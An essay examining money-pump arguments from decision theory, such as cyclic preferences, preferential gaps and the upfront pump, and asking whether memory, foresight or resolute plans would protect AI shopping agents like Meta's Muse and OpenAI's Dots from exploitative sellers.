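# Memory and Commitments as Protection for AI Agents Against Money Pumps

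## Money pumps and what an AI agent remembers

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The same trades can also take money from software that buys and sells on someone's behalf. An obvious defence is to let the software remember the offers it has had and the trades it has made, and to hold it to its earlier decisions. Whether this works depends a good deal on the software's preferences and on what it actually retains from one trade to the next.

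The first published example dates from 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a Mr. S., whose preferences among three academic jobs ran in a circle. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, gives a short account of it, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with a corrupt dean. The victim has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (contract C), which pays a lot more. The dean takes a $20 bribe to swap the contracts. The victim prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to contract C, since it brings more prestige for a little less money, and pays another $20 to switch. The victim prefers contract A to contract B for the same reason, and pays a third $20 to switch back. The victim now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and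 the dean can offer contract C again.

Davidson and his co-authors credited the example to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. Gustafsson is not sure they meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept. They may have wanted only to show that he would regret whichever job he picked, because he would always prefer another.

### The pump in letters

An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. Someone with a sweet tooth strictly prefers coffee with three lumps of sugar to coffee with one. The dean's victim has cyclic preferences, which run in a circle: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

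One more term makes the trick precise. A souring of an option is the same option made certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, and otherwise left alone. Contract A with a $20 bribe attached is a souring of contract A, written A⁻. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, it prefers A by some margin, perhaps a tiny one, so there should be a charge small enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. (This closes off the cheap escape of an agent that simply never pays for anything.) The exploiter, meaning whoever offers the trades and gains from the loss, then proceeds as follows:

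1. The agent holds A. The exploiter offers C, and the agent accepts, because C ≻ A.
2. The exploiter offers B for C, and the agent accepts, because B ≻ C.
3. The exploiter offers A⁻ for B, and the agent accepts, because A⁻ ≻ B.

The agent began with A and ends with A⁻. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a single payment is enough, so the other payments in the 1955 story are unnecessary. The agent here judges each offer as if it were the last, which philosophers call myopic choice. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can sometimes avoid the pump by looking ahead.

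A sensible-looking rule can produce cyclic preferences even if the designer didn't intend them. Gustafsson cites an example from 1954 in which someone compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on at least two. If a shopping agent used that rule on three laptops, it might rank them, from best to worst, A, B, C on price, B, C, A on weight, and C, A, B on battery life. Laptop A then beats B on price and battery life, B beats C on price and weight, and C beats A on weight and battery life. The agent now has the same cyclic preferences as the dean's victim. An agent that follows the majority vote of a three-person household can also end up with cyclic preferences.

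### Preferences with gaps

Preferences can also fail to settle a comparison. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If they are indifferent, charging one cent for the apple should make them choose the orange. If they still cannot rank the two, they have a preferential gap, which a slight improvement or worsening of one option does not resolve. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a gap as insensitive to slight worsening, since otherwise it would be hard to find any practical difference between a gap and indifference.

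A gap allows a pump with only two trades. Let A be the apple, B the orange, and A⁻ the apple minus a small payment, with a gap between A and B and another between A⁻ and B. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers B for A, then A⁻ for B. In neither trade does the agent prefer what it holds to what it is offered, so it can accept both without going against its preferences. It then holds A⁻, even though it prefers A (A ≻ A⁻).

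This pump is weaker than the cyclic one. The agent with cyclic preferences wants each trade, whereas the agent with a gap is free to accept or refuse. If it takes the orange and then makes no further trade, the exploiter has only swapped one fruit for another. Gustafsson therefore thinks the two-trade version is implausible as a scheme for making money, though he then constructs a longer one that pushes the agent at every step.

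His verdict seems right for a single pass. An agent that tosses a coin at every preferential gap makes both trades one time in four. But if the exploiter can repeat an offer and the agent forgets that it refused, then each time the agent, still holding the orange, considers the soured apple as if for the first time. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is one in 1,024, so it is almost certain to make the trade within ten offers, even though its preferences don't require it to.

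### What an agent keeps and what it loses

A current AI agent is a language model inside a program that feeds it text and carries out the actions it selects. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally don't change while the agent works, so they hold no record of its trades. The model works from its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its searches and purchases. Within a session, one continuous run of the agent, the context serves as memory, so an agent that swapped A for C twenty minutes ago can read that it did so. But the context has a limited length. When a session runs long, the program may drop older passages or replace them with a summary, which is likely to leave out details such as a trade the agent refused early in the day. The context is lost when the session ends.

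An agent retains information between sessions only if something outside the model stores it. Some agents write notes to themselves, which the program loads at the start of the next session. Others have a larger store of past conversations and transactions, which the program searches for entries that look relevant to the current task. The agent can't use an entry that the search misses. These notes and searchable records are the agent's persistent memory, and an attacker may be able to plant false entries in them (memory poisoning).

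An agent can also check external records, such as bank statements, a shop's order history and confirmation emails. These are often the best evidence available, because other parties keep them for their own reasons, but they mostly cover completed transactions. A bank statement shows that $20 left the account, but not which offers the agent declined or what it could have kept without paying.

Suppose the exploiter spreads the three-trade pump over three sessions. The agent swaps A for C on Monday and C for B on Wednesday, and on Friday the exploiter offers it A⁻ for B. If only its current holdings carry over between sessions, the agent can see on Friday that it has B and prefers A⁻, but it has no record of ever owning A. It therefore can't take Monday's trade into account, however well it reasons.

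### Agents that already shop

Since the autumn of 2026, personal agents have been spending real money. Meta opened Muse to users in the United States and Canada on 8 September, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) described it as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. Six weeks later, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people had set one up, and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI gave its personal agents, called Dots, a digital wallet on 13 November, starting with American subscribers on the Pro plan, and extended it to those on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

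Meta and OpenAI both advertise agents that get to know their users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that Muse learns from conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among other uses, noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the agent needs some record of the purchase. The refund request also reopens a completed deal. A money pump needs deals that can be reopened, because the agent has to get back goods it has already traded away. In ordinary commerce, exchanges, rebookings and returns with a fee would make this possible.

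For now the main safeguard is the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Muse works in much the same way. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs a separate approval even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Approval is a sensible defence against purchases the user never wanted, but a much poorer one against a money pump, whose trades all look acceptable one at a time. Suppose an airline offers to move a traveller from a morning flight to a shorter evening one at no charge, and a week later offers the morning flight back for $15. The traveller cannot really rank the two flights and may well tap "approve" both times. Remembering the first change might make them balk at the second, but they might not remember it if they approve forty such requests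 a month.

Even this check may weaken. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let personal agents deal directly with the agents of businesses. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. So the seller may soon be software too, quite possibly with a full log of every offer it has made, and the maker of the buyer's agent will have an interest in sales going through.

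### Schick's reply

The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed in his 1986 paper *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* that memory can stop a money pump. After a trade or two, Mr. S. can look back, see which way the trades are going, and conclude that the next one is worth nothing to him. He then won't pay for it, and the pump stops. He doesn't have to give up his preferences among the three jobs. He still prefers the full professorship to the associate one when asked about those two alone, but he can value the swap at nothing when it comes after the others.

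The money pump depends on the assumption that Mr. S. values each trade independently of the trades he has already made. He would pay $20 to move from A to C, $20 to move from C to B and $20 to move from B to A, but without that assumption it does not follow that he would pay $60 to make all three moves in a row. People often don't value trades independently, and there is nothing odd about that. For example, someone who gladly pays $20 for an umbrella will not pay $20 for a second one five minutes later. Schick made the same complaint about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

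Gustafsson cites Schick's pages for a slightly different objection, that an agent with foresight can see that some of the trades are not in its interest. The two objections are easy to confuse, since a person who remembers trading in a circle can guess what is coming. But an AI agent may be able to look back without being able to look ahead, because looking back requires only a surviving record of its trades, not any idea of the offers still to come.

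If an agent minds having lost money to a pump, *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that the loss is a sunk cost. By the third offer, A is gone. The agent holds B, can have A⁻, and prefers A⁻ to B, so on this view it should not matter that A was once available for free. Gustafsson relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that accepts this principle could remember everything and still hold that the past, by itself, gives it no reason to refuse.

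The sunk-cost answer is stronger against the last trade of a single round than in the dean's office. In the dean's office, the first $60 is sunk but the next $20 is not, and a victim who has gone through the trades once has excellent evidence about where contract C leads. Separability allows an agent to use memory as evidence about the future. But when no further offers are coming, there is nothing left to predict, so Schick's agent has to let the past itself change what it will accept, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational.

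Someone responsible for a user's money may not need to settle that dispute, because a safeguard that a decision theorist faults at the final step can still protect the money well. Gustafsson aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he explicitly does not claim that they are likely to have bad effects. He also allows that losing to an exploiter who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. That would excuse a forgetful agent that faces a seller with perfect records, but the user would still lose money.

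However, it matters when the agent notices the pump. If it refuses only the third trade, it saves the payment but ends up with B, which it likes less than the A it started with. If it had stopped one trade earlier, it would have C, which it prefers to A.

### Three jobs for memory

Schick's agent uses memory to notice a cycle. To do this, it needs a record of what it has held and in what order, and a way to recognise that A⁻ is A with a charge on it. Recognising this is easy with three labelled contracts and harder when a seller renames the product. After noticing a cycle, the agent still needs a rule for what to do next.

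Memory can instead rule options out because of past refusals. An agent might follow the rule never to choose an option strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it turned down earlier. In the two-trade pump, the agent then keeps the orange, because the soured apple is strictly worse than the apple it gave up. The agent doesn't have to detect a pattern or suspect anyone, but it needs to know what it has turned down, including whatever it gave up in a trade, and a bank statement doesn't show this. The rule can leave an agent with cyclic preferences no permitted choice. If each of A, B and C is strictly worse than one of the others, an agent that has turned down all three may not choose any of them.

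A third use of memory is to carry a plan or a promise forward. The agent decides at the outset to keep A, and then refuses every offer, including those it would otherwise accept. Philosophers call this resolute choice and disagree about whether it is rational. An agent could forget every trade it made and still be safe if a note to keep A reaches the next session and the agent acts on it. Even a complete log will not protect an agent that reads about its earlier plan and sees no reason to follow it.

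## When looking ahead is enough and when it fails

Memory takes work to build and protect, so designers of a trading agent should first ask whether it needs to remember its past. An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid the simplest money pump by looking ahead, without a log or earlier promises. But an exploiter can redesign the pump, and in one version the agent loses money because it looks ahead.

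### Three ways to choose

In the standard pump, the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and stops as soon as the agent refuses a trade. The agent's preferences are A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Since it prefers C to A, it also prefers C to A⁻.

A myopic agent, taking each offer on its own, accepts all three and ends up with A⁻.

A naive agent looks at every outcome it could still reach, picks one it would be content with, and takes the next step towards it, without considering whether it will change its mind on the way. With cyclic preferences, picking an outcome is difficult because the agent prefers another outcome to each of the four. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore uses a weaker test, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option only if another option beats it and also beats everything it beats. A⁻ beats only B, while A beats both A⁻ and B, so the rule excludes A⁻ and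 allows the other three. Suppose the naive agent picks B. It accepts C and then B, as planned. Then the exploiter offers A⁻. A is now out of reach, and the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts A⁻, the one outcome it had ruled out at the start.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last offer:

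1. At the third offer the agent would take A⁻, because it prefers A⁻ to B.
2. At the second offer, taking B would therefore lead to A⁻. The real choice is between C and A⁻, so the agent would keep C.
3. At the first offer, taking C therefore means ending up with C. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade, pays nothing and ends up with something it prefers to what it had. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) shows that a sophisticated agent is safe in any pump of this kind, however long the cycle and however many rounds the exploiter plans, as long as the exploiter stops offering trades once the agent refuses one. The agent correctly predicts what it will end up with if it makes the first trade, so it makes that trade only if it prefers that outcome to what it has.

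Looking ahead takes almost no memory. The agent can work out its position from what it holds. If it holds C, it must be facing the second offer. Even if it lost its whole log, it could redo the calculation, provided it still knew which offers lay ahead.

Backward induction is less useful to an agent with a preferential gap. In the two-trade pump with the apple and the orange, the agent can't predict whether it would later take the soured apple or keep the orange, because its preferences permit both. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that it is unclear how the agent should take that later choice into account when considering the first trade.

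### An exploiter who keeps asking

Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump. In 1997 he found that a persistent exploiter can still pump an agent that looks ahead. This exploiter makes exactly three offers, and if the agent refuses one, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage.

The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds, because it always prefers what the exploiter offers and no further offers follow. At the second offer, if the agent already has C, it will end up with A⁻ if it accepts B, and with B if it refuses, because the exploiter will offer B again. It prefers A⁻, so it accepts. If it still has A, it will end up with B if it accepts C, and with C if it refuses. It prefers B, so it accepts in this case too. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so the agent accepts. It makes all three trades and pays to get back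 what it had at the start.

A refusal no longer ends the dealing, but only leaves the agent one step further back on the cycle, with something it likes less. Rabinowicz proves the same result for any number of stages, assuming that the small payments never add up to enough to reverse a preference.

The standard objection is that, after making a mistake, an agent may be unwise to assume that it will choose well from then on. If accepting the first offer is rational, refusing it is such a mistake. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that expects to make some mistakes. It expects that if it accepted C, it would refuse the next two offers and keep C, but that if it refused C, it would go on to get B. It prefers B to C, so it refuses. This makes accepting irrational, which fits the agent's expectation that it would choose badly afterwards. Its pessimism is therefore consistent, and the exploiter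 gets no money.

Rabinowicz answered, for longer versions of the standard pump, that an agent with a firm belief in its own rationality could dismiss a few past errors as isolated. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this covers only agents with such a belief, and that an agent that had refused twice in a row should suspect that it tends to refuse. Dougherty also faults Rabinowicz for saying that only the final choice comes after a mistake, but Rabinowicz was discussing the standard pump, where this is true. For software, a lot depends on how the agent chooses. If a few lines of code do the backward induction, a stray refusal is probably a glitch. If a language model reasons anew about each offer, whatever caused one error may well cause another.

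Dougherty's own pump doesn't require the agent to predict its own choices. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. Mr Whippee offers Jones strawberry in exchange for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate, on the same terms. Jones prefers the final collection with each trade to the one without it, whatever Jones does about the other two. After all three trades, Jones has the same three pints and less money. The argument assumes that Jones's preferences between flavours don't depend on how many pints are in the freezer, and that one choice doesn't influence the next. It therefore fits an agent with a large stock, such as a dealer with a warehouse, better than one with a single item, such as a traveller with one seat on a plane.

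### Paying at the first offer

In 2001, Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* dropped the need for robust trust, but its victim only misses a gain and loses nothing it already had. The agent starts with A and could trade to B, then C, then A⁺, which is A plus some money. It prefers C to A⁺, B to C, and A to B, so it never makes the first trade and never gets the extra money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* replaced the benefit at the end with a charge at the beginning.

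They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A, and the exploiter announces three offers: A⁻ for A, then B for A, then C for A. This time an acceptance ends the dealing and a refusal brings the next offer. The dean from 1955 might say to Mr. S.: "For $20 I'll leave you alone with contract A. Otherwise I'll offer you contract B, and if you turn that down, contract C." Mr. S. knows that he would swap A for C at the last offer. When the dean offers B, he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So he is now choosing between B and keeping A for $20, and he pays the $20. He could have kept contract A without paying by refusing all three offers.

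The objection about trust doesn't apply here, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing. Suppose that refusing the first offer were no mistake. The agent would then reach the second offer with no reason to distrust itself. If refusing again were no mistake either, it would reach the third offer still trusting itself and take C. But then the second refusal was a mistake, since the agent could have had B, which it prefers to C. So it would take B at the second offer, and refusing the first offer leads to B. Since the agent prefers A⁻ to B, the first refusal was a mistake after all. The argument never assumes that the agent chooses well after choosing badly. The same reasoning fails for repeated offers, because one would have to show that accepting leads to A⁻, and nothing would guarantee that if accepting were itself a mistake.

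If the agent's preferences hold at any price as long as successive offers differ by one cent, the exploiter can take more than a million dollars at the first offer. To do this, the exploiter must announce about 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. Any sensible spending limit would prevent the loss.

The next table shows what each kind of agent ends up with in the three pumps. Every agent starts with A, and the naive agent uses the uncovered-choice rule. Only A⁻ involves a payment.

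| | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A⁻ | A⁻ | C |
| Naive | A, C or A⁻ | B, C or A⁻ | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A⁻ | A⁻ |

None of the three rules is safe in all three pumps, but the myopic agent does very well in the upfront pump. It turns down A⁻ and B because it prefers A to both, and it takes C. An exploiter therefore has to know how the agent chooses, but a seller who meets thousands of copies of the same shopping agent can find out by trial and error.

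Philosophers have proposed a more cautious kind of foresight, called self-regulation. It forbids any step that may lead, through choices the agent is allowed to make, to an outcome the agent wouldn't pick from the full list, as long as the agent can avoid such steps. A self-regulating agent refuses A⁻ in the upfront pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents another pump that self-regulation can't stop. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that will turn into A, B or C with equal chances. The exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for one cent. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer, for two cents, to swap the good it drew for the one it prefers. The agent knows it would accept. But swapping each possible result for the preferred one still gives it equal chances of A, B and C, and leaves it two cents poorer. So it pays the one cent. Self-regulation doesn't forbid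 this, because paying and refusing both lead to outcomes the agent wouldn't pick from the full list.

Memory gives the agent little protection against the upfront pump, because the agent loses its money on the first trade, when its record of the encounter is still empty. Schick's agent stops once it sees which way the trades are going, but here it has no earlier trades to look at. Records of past dealings with the same seller wouldn't add much either, because the agent already knows every offer the seller will make. It pays because it can't count on itself to turn down B and C later. A plan to keep A would solve that problem if the agent could rely on itself to follow the plan, but philosophers who debate resolute choice disagree about whether it could.

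### Offers nobody announced

All of these arguments assume that the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. Philosophers have a good reason to assume this, because they want to show that something is wrong with the agent's preferences, and a loss to a better-informed exploiter wouldn't show that. Rabinowicz therefore requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan. Gustafsson also considers it irrelevant whether anyone is likely to meet such a pump, because he thinks the rationality of a set of preferences can't depend on which situations come up.

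For a designer, it matters a great deal how likely a pump is and what the agent will know when it meets one. In the LessWrong discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, one commenter asks how anyone could know what actions will be available to them in the far future. A shopping agent often can't know what will be available next week, because it meets offers one at a time. The seller may not have planned the next offer, which could depend on stock or a competitor's prices.

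A deliberate exploiter can also choose whether to announce its offers in advance. The standard pump works best when it doesn't. A sophisticated agent that doesn't expect a second or third offer can't reason back from them, so it behaves like the myopic agent, accepts all three trades and ends up with A⁻. The upfront pump needs the announcement, because an agent that doesn't know offers of B and C are coming sees only a request to pay for what it already owns, and refuses. So when offers come as surprises, the standard pump is the one to worry about, and a record can reveal it because the loss builds up over several trades.

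Even an agent that knows the sequence may not reason backwards. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on a large set of games, including ten-round games in which each player gains by defecting in any single round. The prompt gave the number of rounds, so backward induction implies defecting throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, but Affonso thinks it treated each round as a separate decision, in which case it reached the backward-induction answer without looking ahead. Cooperation in the last round might also come from a preference for fairness, so these results are only indirect evidence about foresight. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k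 Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives more direct evidence on smaller models. It finds that no model it covers, up to 32 billion parameters, carries out backward induction, although the largest does respond to a stated number of rounds. At all but one randomness setting, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount even when the prompt made clear that it was the last round.

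Backward induction starts from the last step, so an agent can't use it without being told when the dealing will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error on this point in its first version. That version scored models against the backward-induction prediction for a 15-round game, but the prompts never mentioned the number of rounds. Steady cooperation can be rational in a game with an unknown end, so the models' high cooperation rates were not evidence of poor foresight.

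A trade record can partly replace the missing announcement. Suppose the agent holds C and a seller offers B. If the agent accepts, the seller may then offer A⁻, which the agent would take. The agent prefers B to C but C to A⁻, so whether it should accept B depends on how likely the offer of A⁻ is. If the agent can see from its log that this seller followed nine of its last ten swaps with an offer to swap back for a fee, it has good reason to keep C. This is ordinary forecasting, which Decision-Tree Separability allows. If the forecast fails, the agent can still see from the log, at the third offer, that it is about to buy back something it used to own.

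### Losses without cycles or gaps

Giving an agent complete preferences with no cycles removes the pumps described so far, but it isn't always enough. Rabinowicz imagines a couple who share assets but make their own decisions. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. They start with X. An exploiter trades Y to the wife for X, then Z to the husband for Y, then X back to the wife for Z, and collects a small payment for each trade. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and both can see what is happening. A company that lets several agents buy from one account is in the same position.

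The latest extension of the argument, Elga and Gustafsson's (2026) *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, applies to a single agent that has complete preferences without cycles and cares about how good its evidence is. Suppose a known urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and an unknown urn holds red and black balls in a mix the agent has no information about. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the known urn to the same ticket on the unknown urn. It also prefers the known urn for tickets on black.

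Now suppose that someone draws a ball from each urn and will reveal only whether the colours match. If they match, the two red tickets are worth the same, and so are the two black ones, so the agent no longer prefers the known urn. If they differ, a red ticket on one urn pays exactly when a black ticket on the other does. If the agent then ranks the unknown urn's red ticket at least as high as the known urn's, its original preference between the red tickets disappears under either answer. If it ranks the known urn's red ticket higher, it is also ranking the unknown urn's black ticket above the known urn's, so its original preference between the black tickets disappears under either answer.

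Suppose it is the red tickets. The agent holds the known urn's red ticket with a small fee attached. The exploiter offers to end the matter for one more cent. If the agent refuses, it will learn whether the colours match, and the exploiter will then offer to swap its ticket for the unknown urn's red ticket, without the fee. The agent foresees that it would accept whatever it learned. But for now it would rather pay the extra cent than end up with the unknown urn's ticket, so it pays. It has spent money to avoid free information, and the loss again comes at the first trade.

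The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay complete and transitive when it learns something new, that its tastes don't change, and that it ignores possibilities the news has ruled out. It also assumes that a small enough fee never overturns a strict preference, and that the agent knows the whole sequence and can predict its own rational choices. The agent doesn't have to trust itself after a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that the step from being exploitable to being irrational needs its own defence.

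Myopic and naive agents don't fall for this version, so Elga and Gustafsson give them another. The agent starts with the unknown urn's ticket plus a small bonus and swaps it for the known urn's ticket with a fee. After the news, it swaps back to the unknown urn's ticket, without the bonus. The loss comes at the second trade, and an agent with a record of its original ticket could foresee it.

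## Sticking to a plan: resolute choice and its critics

In the upfront pump, Mr. S. pays $20 because he can't count on himself to turn down the later offers. With resolute choice, he would plan at the start to refuse all three, stick to the plan and keep contract A for nothing. Edward McClennen gave resolute choice its fullest defence in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. One of its late chapters, *Connections* (2012) in the online edition, presents it as the solution to a specific problem, which is how an agent can stay consistent over time if it doesn't evaluate its options in the way that expected utility theory requires. (On that theory, a rational agent ranks options by their probability-weighted value.)

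### Refusing everything in advance

A resolute agent, as Rabinowicz describes it, lists every outcome it could reach from its starting point, picks one that is worth choosing from the whole list, and adopts a plan that leads there. It then carries out every step of the plan. A naive agent begins in the same way but drops its plan as soon as it prefers something else.

In the upfront pump, the list is A, A⁻, B and C. The uncovered-choice rule excludes A⁻ and allows the other three. Suppose the agent plans to keep A:

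1. It refuses A⁻, because it prefers A and now expects to keep it.
2. It refuses B, which it likes less than A, and still expects to keep A.
3. It refuses C, although it prefers C to A.

Only the third refusal goes against the agent's preferences, and it matters least to the exploiter. If the agent accepted the third offer, it would swap A for C at no charge, and the exploiter would still have made no money. The plan protects the agent earlier, by giving it reason to expect that it will keep A. If the agent loses the plan between the first and second offers, it returns to backward induction and takes B, which it likes less than the A⁻ it has just turned down.

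If the trading runs over several sessions, the agent has to find the plan in its notes when the second offer comes and know that it adopted that plan. Its notes may contain several candidate plans, including some it considered and dropped, and "keep A" in a list of possibilities doesn't commit it to anything. Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that an agent can't carry out a commitment unless it also remembers, from adoption until action, how the plan ranked against the alternatives.

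A program that simply obeys stored instructions may not need the reasons behind them. A language model that reasons afresh about each offer probably does, because a bare instruction to keep A will look like a mistake when C is free. A better note would include a warning that the last swap will look attractive, and an explanation that paying the $20 would be worthwhile only if the agent expected to accept that swap. Neither note contains a record of past trades.

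The agent also needs an outcome worth choosing to justify a plan. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle vicious if none of its outcomes is worth choosing when all of them are available, and benign otherwise. An agent with a vicious cycle therefore can't justify any plan. McClennen assumes that some outcome is always worth choosing. A designer can satisfy this assumption by giving the agent a rule such as the uncovered-choice rule, together with a way to break ties.

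### Whether the past can count

The main obstacle to resolute choice is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to what it is rational to choose. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on this principle. Consider two agents at the last offer of the standard pump, each holding B and able to trade it for A⁻. One started with A and traded twice to get B, while the other received B as a gift. They have the same preferences and can reach the same two outcomes. If separability holds, it is rational for both to take A⁻, and the first agent's memory of having owned A makes no difference, however accurate it is.

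The same goes for plans. At the third offer of the upfront pump, an agent that planned to keep A and an agent that had no plan face the same choice between A and C, and both prefer C.

The LessWrong discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* infers from separability that the agents in these arguments have no memory. That goes a little too far, since under separability they can still use what they remember to make forecasts. But a plan to keep A gives the agent no information about the seller, so for resolute choice the result is much the same as having no memory. Anyone who thinks that sticking to a plan is rational has to reject separability. Gustafsson defends separability by examining six ways of being resolute from the literature and rejecting them all, at least as replies to money-pump arguments.

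### Six ways to keep a plan

On the counter-preferential approach, the agent still prefers C to A but refuses C because it planned to. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that an agent's preferences should already cover everything it cares about, so if it prefers, all things considered, to break the plan, then keeping the plan is irrational. One might reply that the agent has done better with the plan than it would have done without one. Gustafsson answers that this is no longer a reason to keep the plan by the third offer, because breaking the plan at that point would get the agent C, which it prefers, and not the outcome it would have had without a plan.

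McClennen's own view is closer to the revision approach, on which adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. By the third offer, the agent prefers A to C, so it has no temptation to resist. Gustafsson mainly objects that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape the pump, those preferences still look irrational. He also notes that refusing an offer and refusing it while changing one's preferences are separate options, and the original pump contains only the first. If someone adds the second, Gustafsson can attach a penalty to it that makes it unattractive.

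The constraint approach goes further and holds that an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer deviate from it. This is hard to believe of people, since someone who has resolved to refuse an offer can plainly still accept it. An agent might have a real way to bind itself, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast. But binding itself is then another extra option, which may also have a price.

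On the second-order approach, the agent keeps its preferences among A, B and C but also has a stronger preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that a preference strong enough to settle the choice belongs in the agent's overall ranking from the start. This leads to the fine-grained approach, on which the agent ranks outcomes together with how it reached them. It can prefer C to A and still prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it". Schick's Mr. S., who values the last swap at nothing because of the swaps before it, has preferences of this kind.

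Gustafsson objects to fine-grained preferences by asking why an agent at the third offer should care about a plan it made at the first. Even when the agent adopted the plan, it preferred to take C over A at the end, and merely having decided otherwise gives it no reason to refuse. Caring about being pumped for its own sake seems to him no more reasonable, because the loss is a sunk cost.

In the upfront pump this sunk-cost objection looks weaker, because the agent still holds A when it decides whether to pay. Gustafsson answers that once the agent has refused A⁻, nobody can pump it any more, so its dislike of being pumped no longer affects its choices. It would then take C at the third offer and therefore B at the second. Since it can foresee this, it should regard A as already lost. This answer works against an agent whose only protection is that it minds being pumped. But an agent that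 cares about its plan foresees that it will refuse both B and C, so A isn't lost. Gustafsson's only remaining objection to such an agent is his earlier question of why it should care about the plan.

The last version, the conservative approach, only requires the agent to keep to its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help in the upfront pump, because the agent prefers C to A at the third offer and so drops its plan. The approach does stop the two-trade pump with the apple and the orange. An agent that has swapped its apple for the orange, and plans to keep the orange, doesn't prefer the soured apple, so it refuses the second trade. Gustafsson doesn't object to an agent that happens to behave like this, but rejects the claim that it would be irrational to do otherwise, because the agent's only reason for not planning to end up with the soured apple was that it could have had the unsoured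 one, and that reason no longer applies. Gustafsson gave much the same answer on the EA Forum to someone who had proposed such a policy, saying that it should not matter to the agent now that it could have chosen A earlier.

### What the objections mean for a machine

Gustafsson's objections are meant to show that resoluteness can't defend cyclic preferences against the charge of irrationality. His objection to the revision approach counts against those preferences most directly, and he says that defeating money pumps this way is a victory for money-pump arguments. The others mostly conclude that keeping the plan is irrational, or that plans don't bind in the way the approach requires. Hardly any of them gives a reason to expect a machine built to keep its plans to lose money. The table shows what each kind of agent ends up with in the upfront pump if it starts with A and plans to keep it.

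| Version | Ends with | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | A | It follows a bad plan as firmly as a good one |
| Revision | A | The new preferences may outlast the dealing |
| Constraint | A | The lock costs something and may be hard to undo |
| Second-order | A | If the wish to be steadfast is too weak, it pays and gets A⁻ |
| Fine-grained, minds breaking plans | A | It may forget that it had a plan |
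| Fine-grained, minds being pumped | B | It likes B less than A⁻ |
| Conservative | A⁻ | The plan lapses when the agent needs it |

The agent that minds being pumped saves the $20 but ends up as an associate professor, and by its own ranking it would have done better to pay. A designer who tells an agent only that it must never fall for a money pump could get this result. Telling it to keep contract A would work better.

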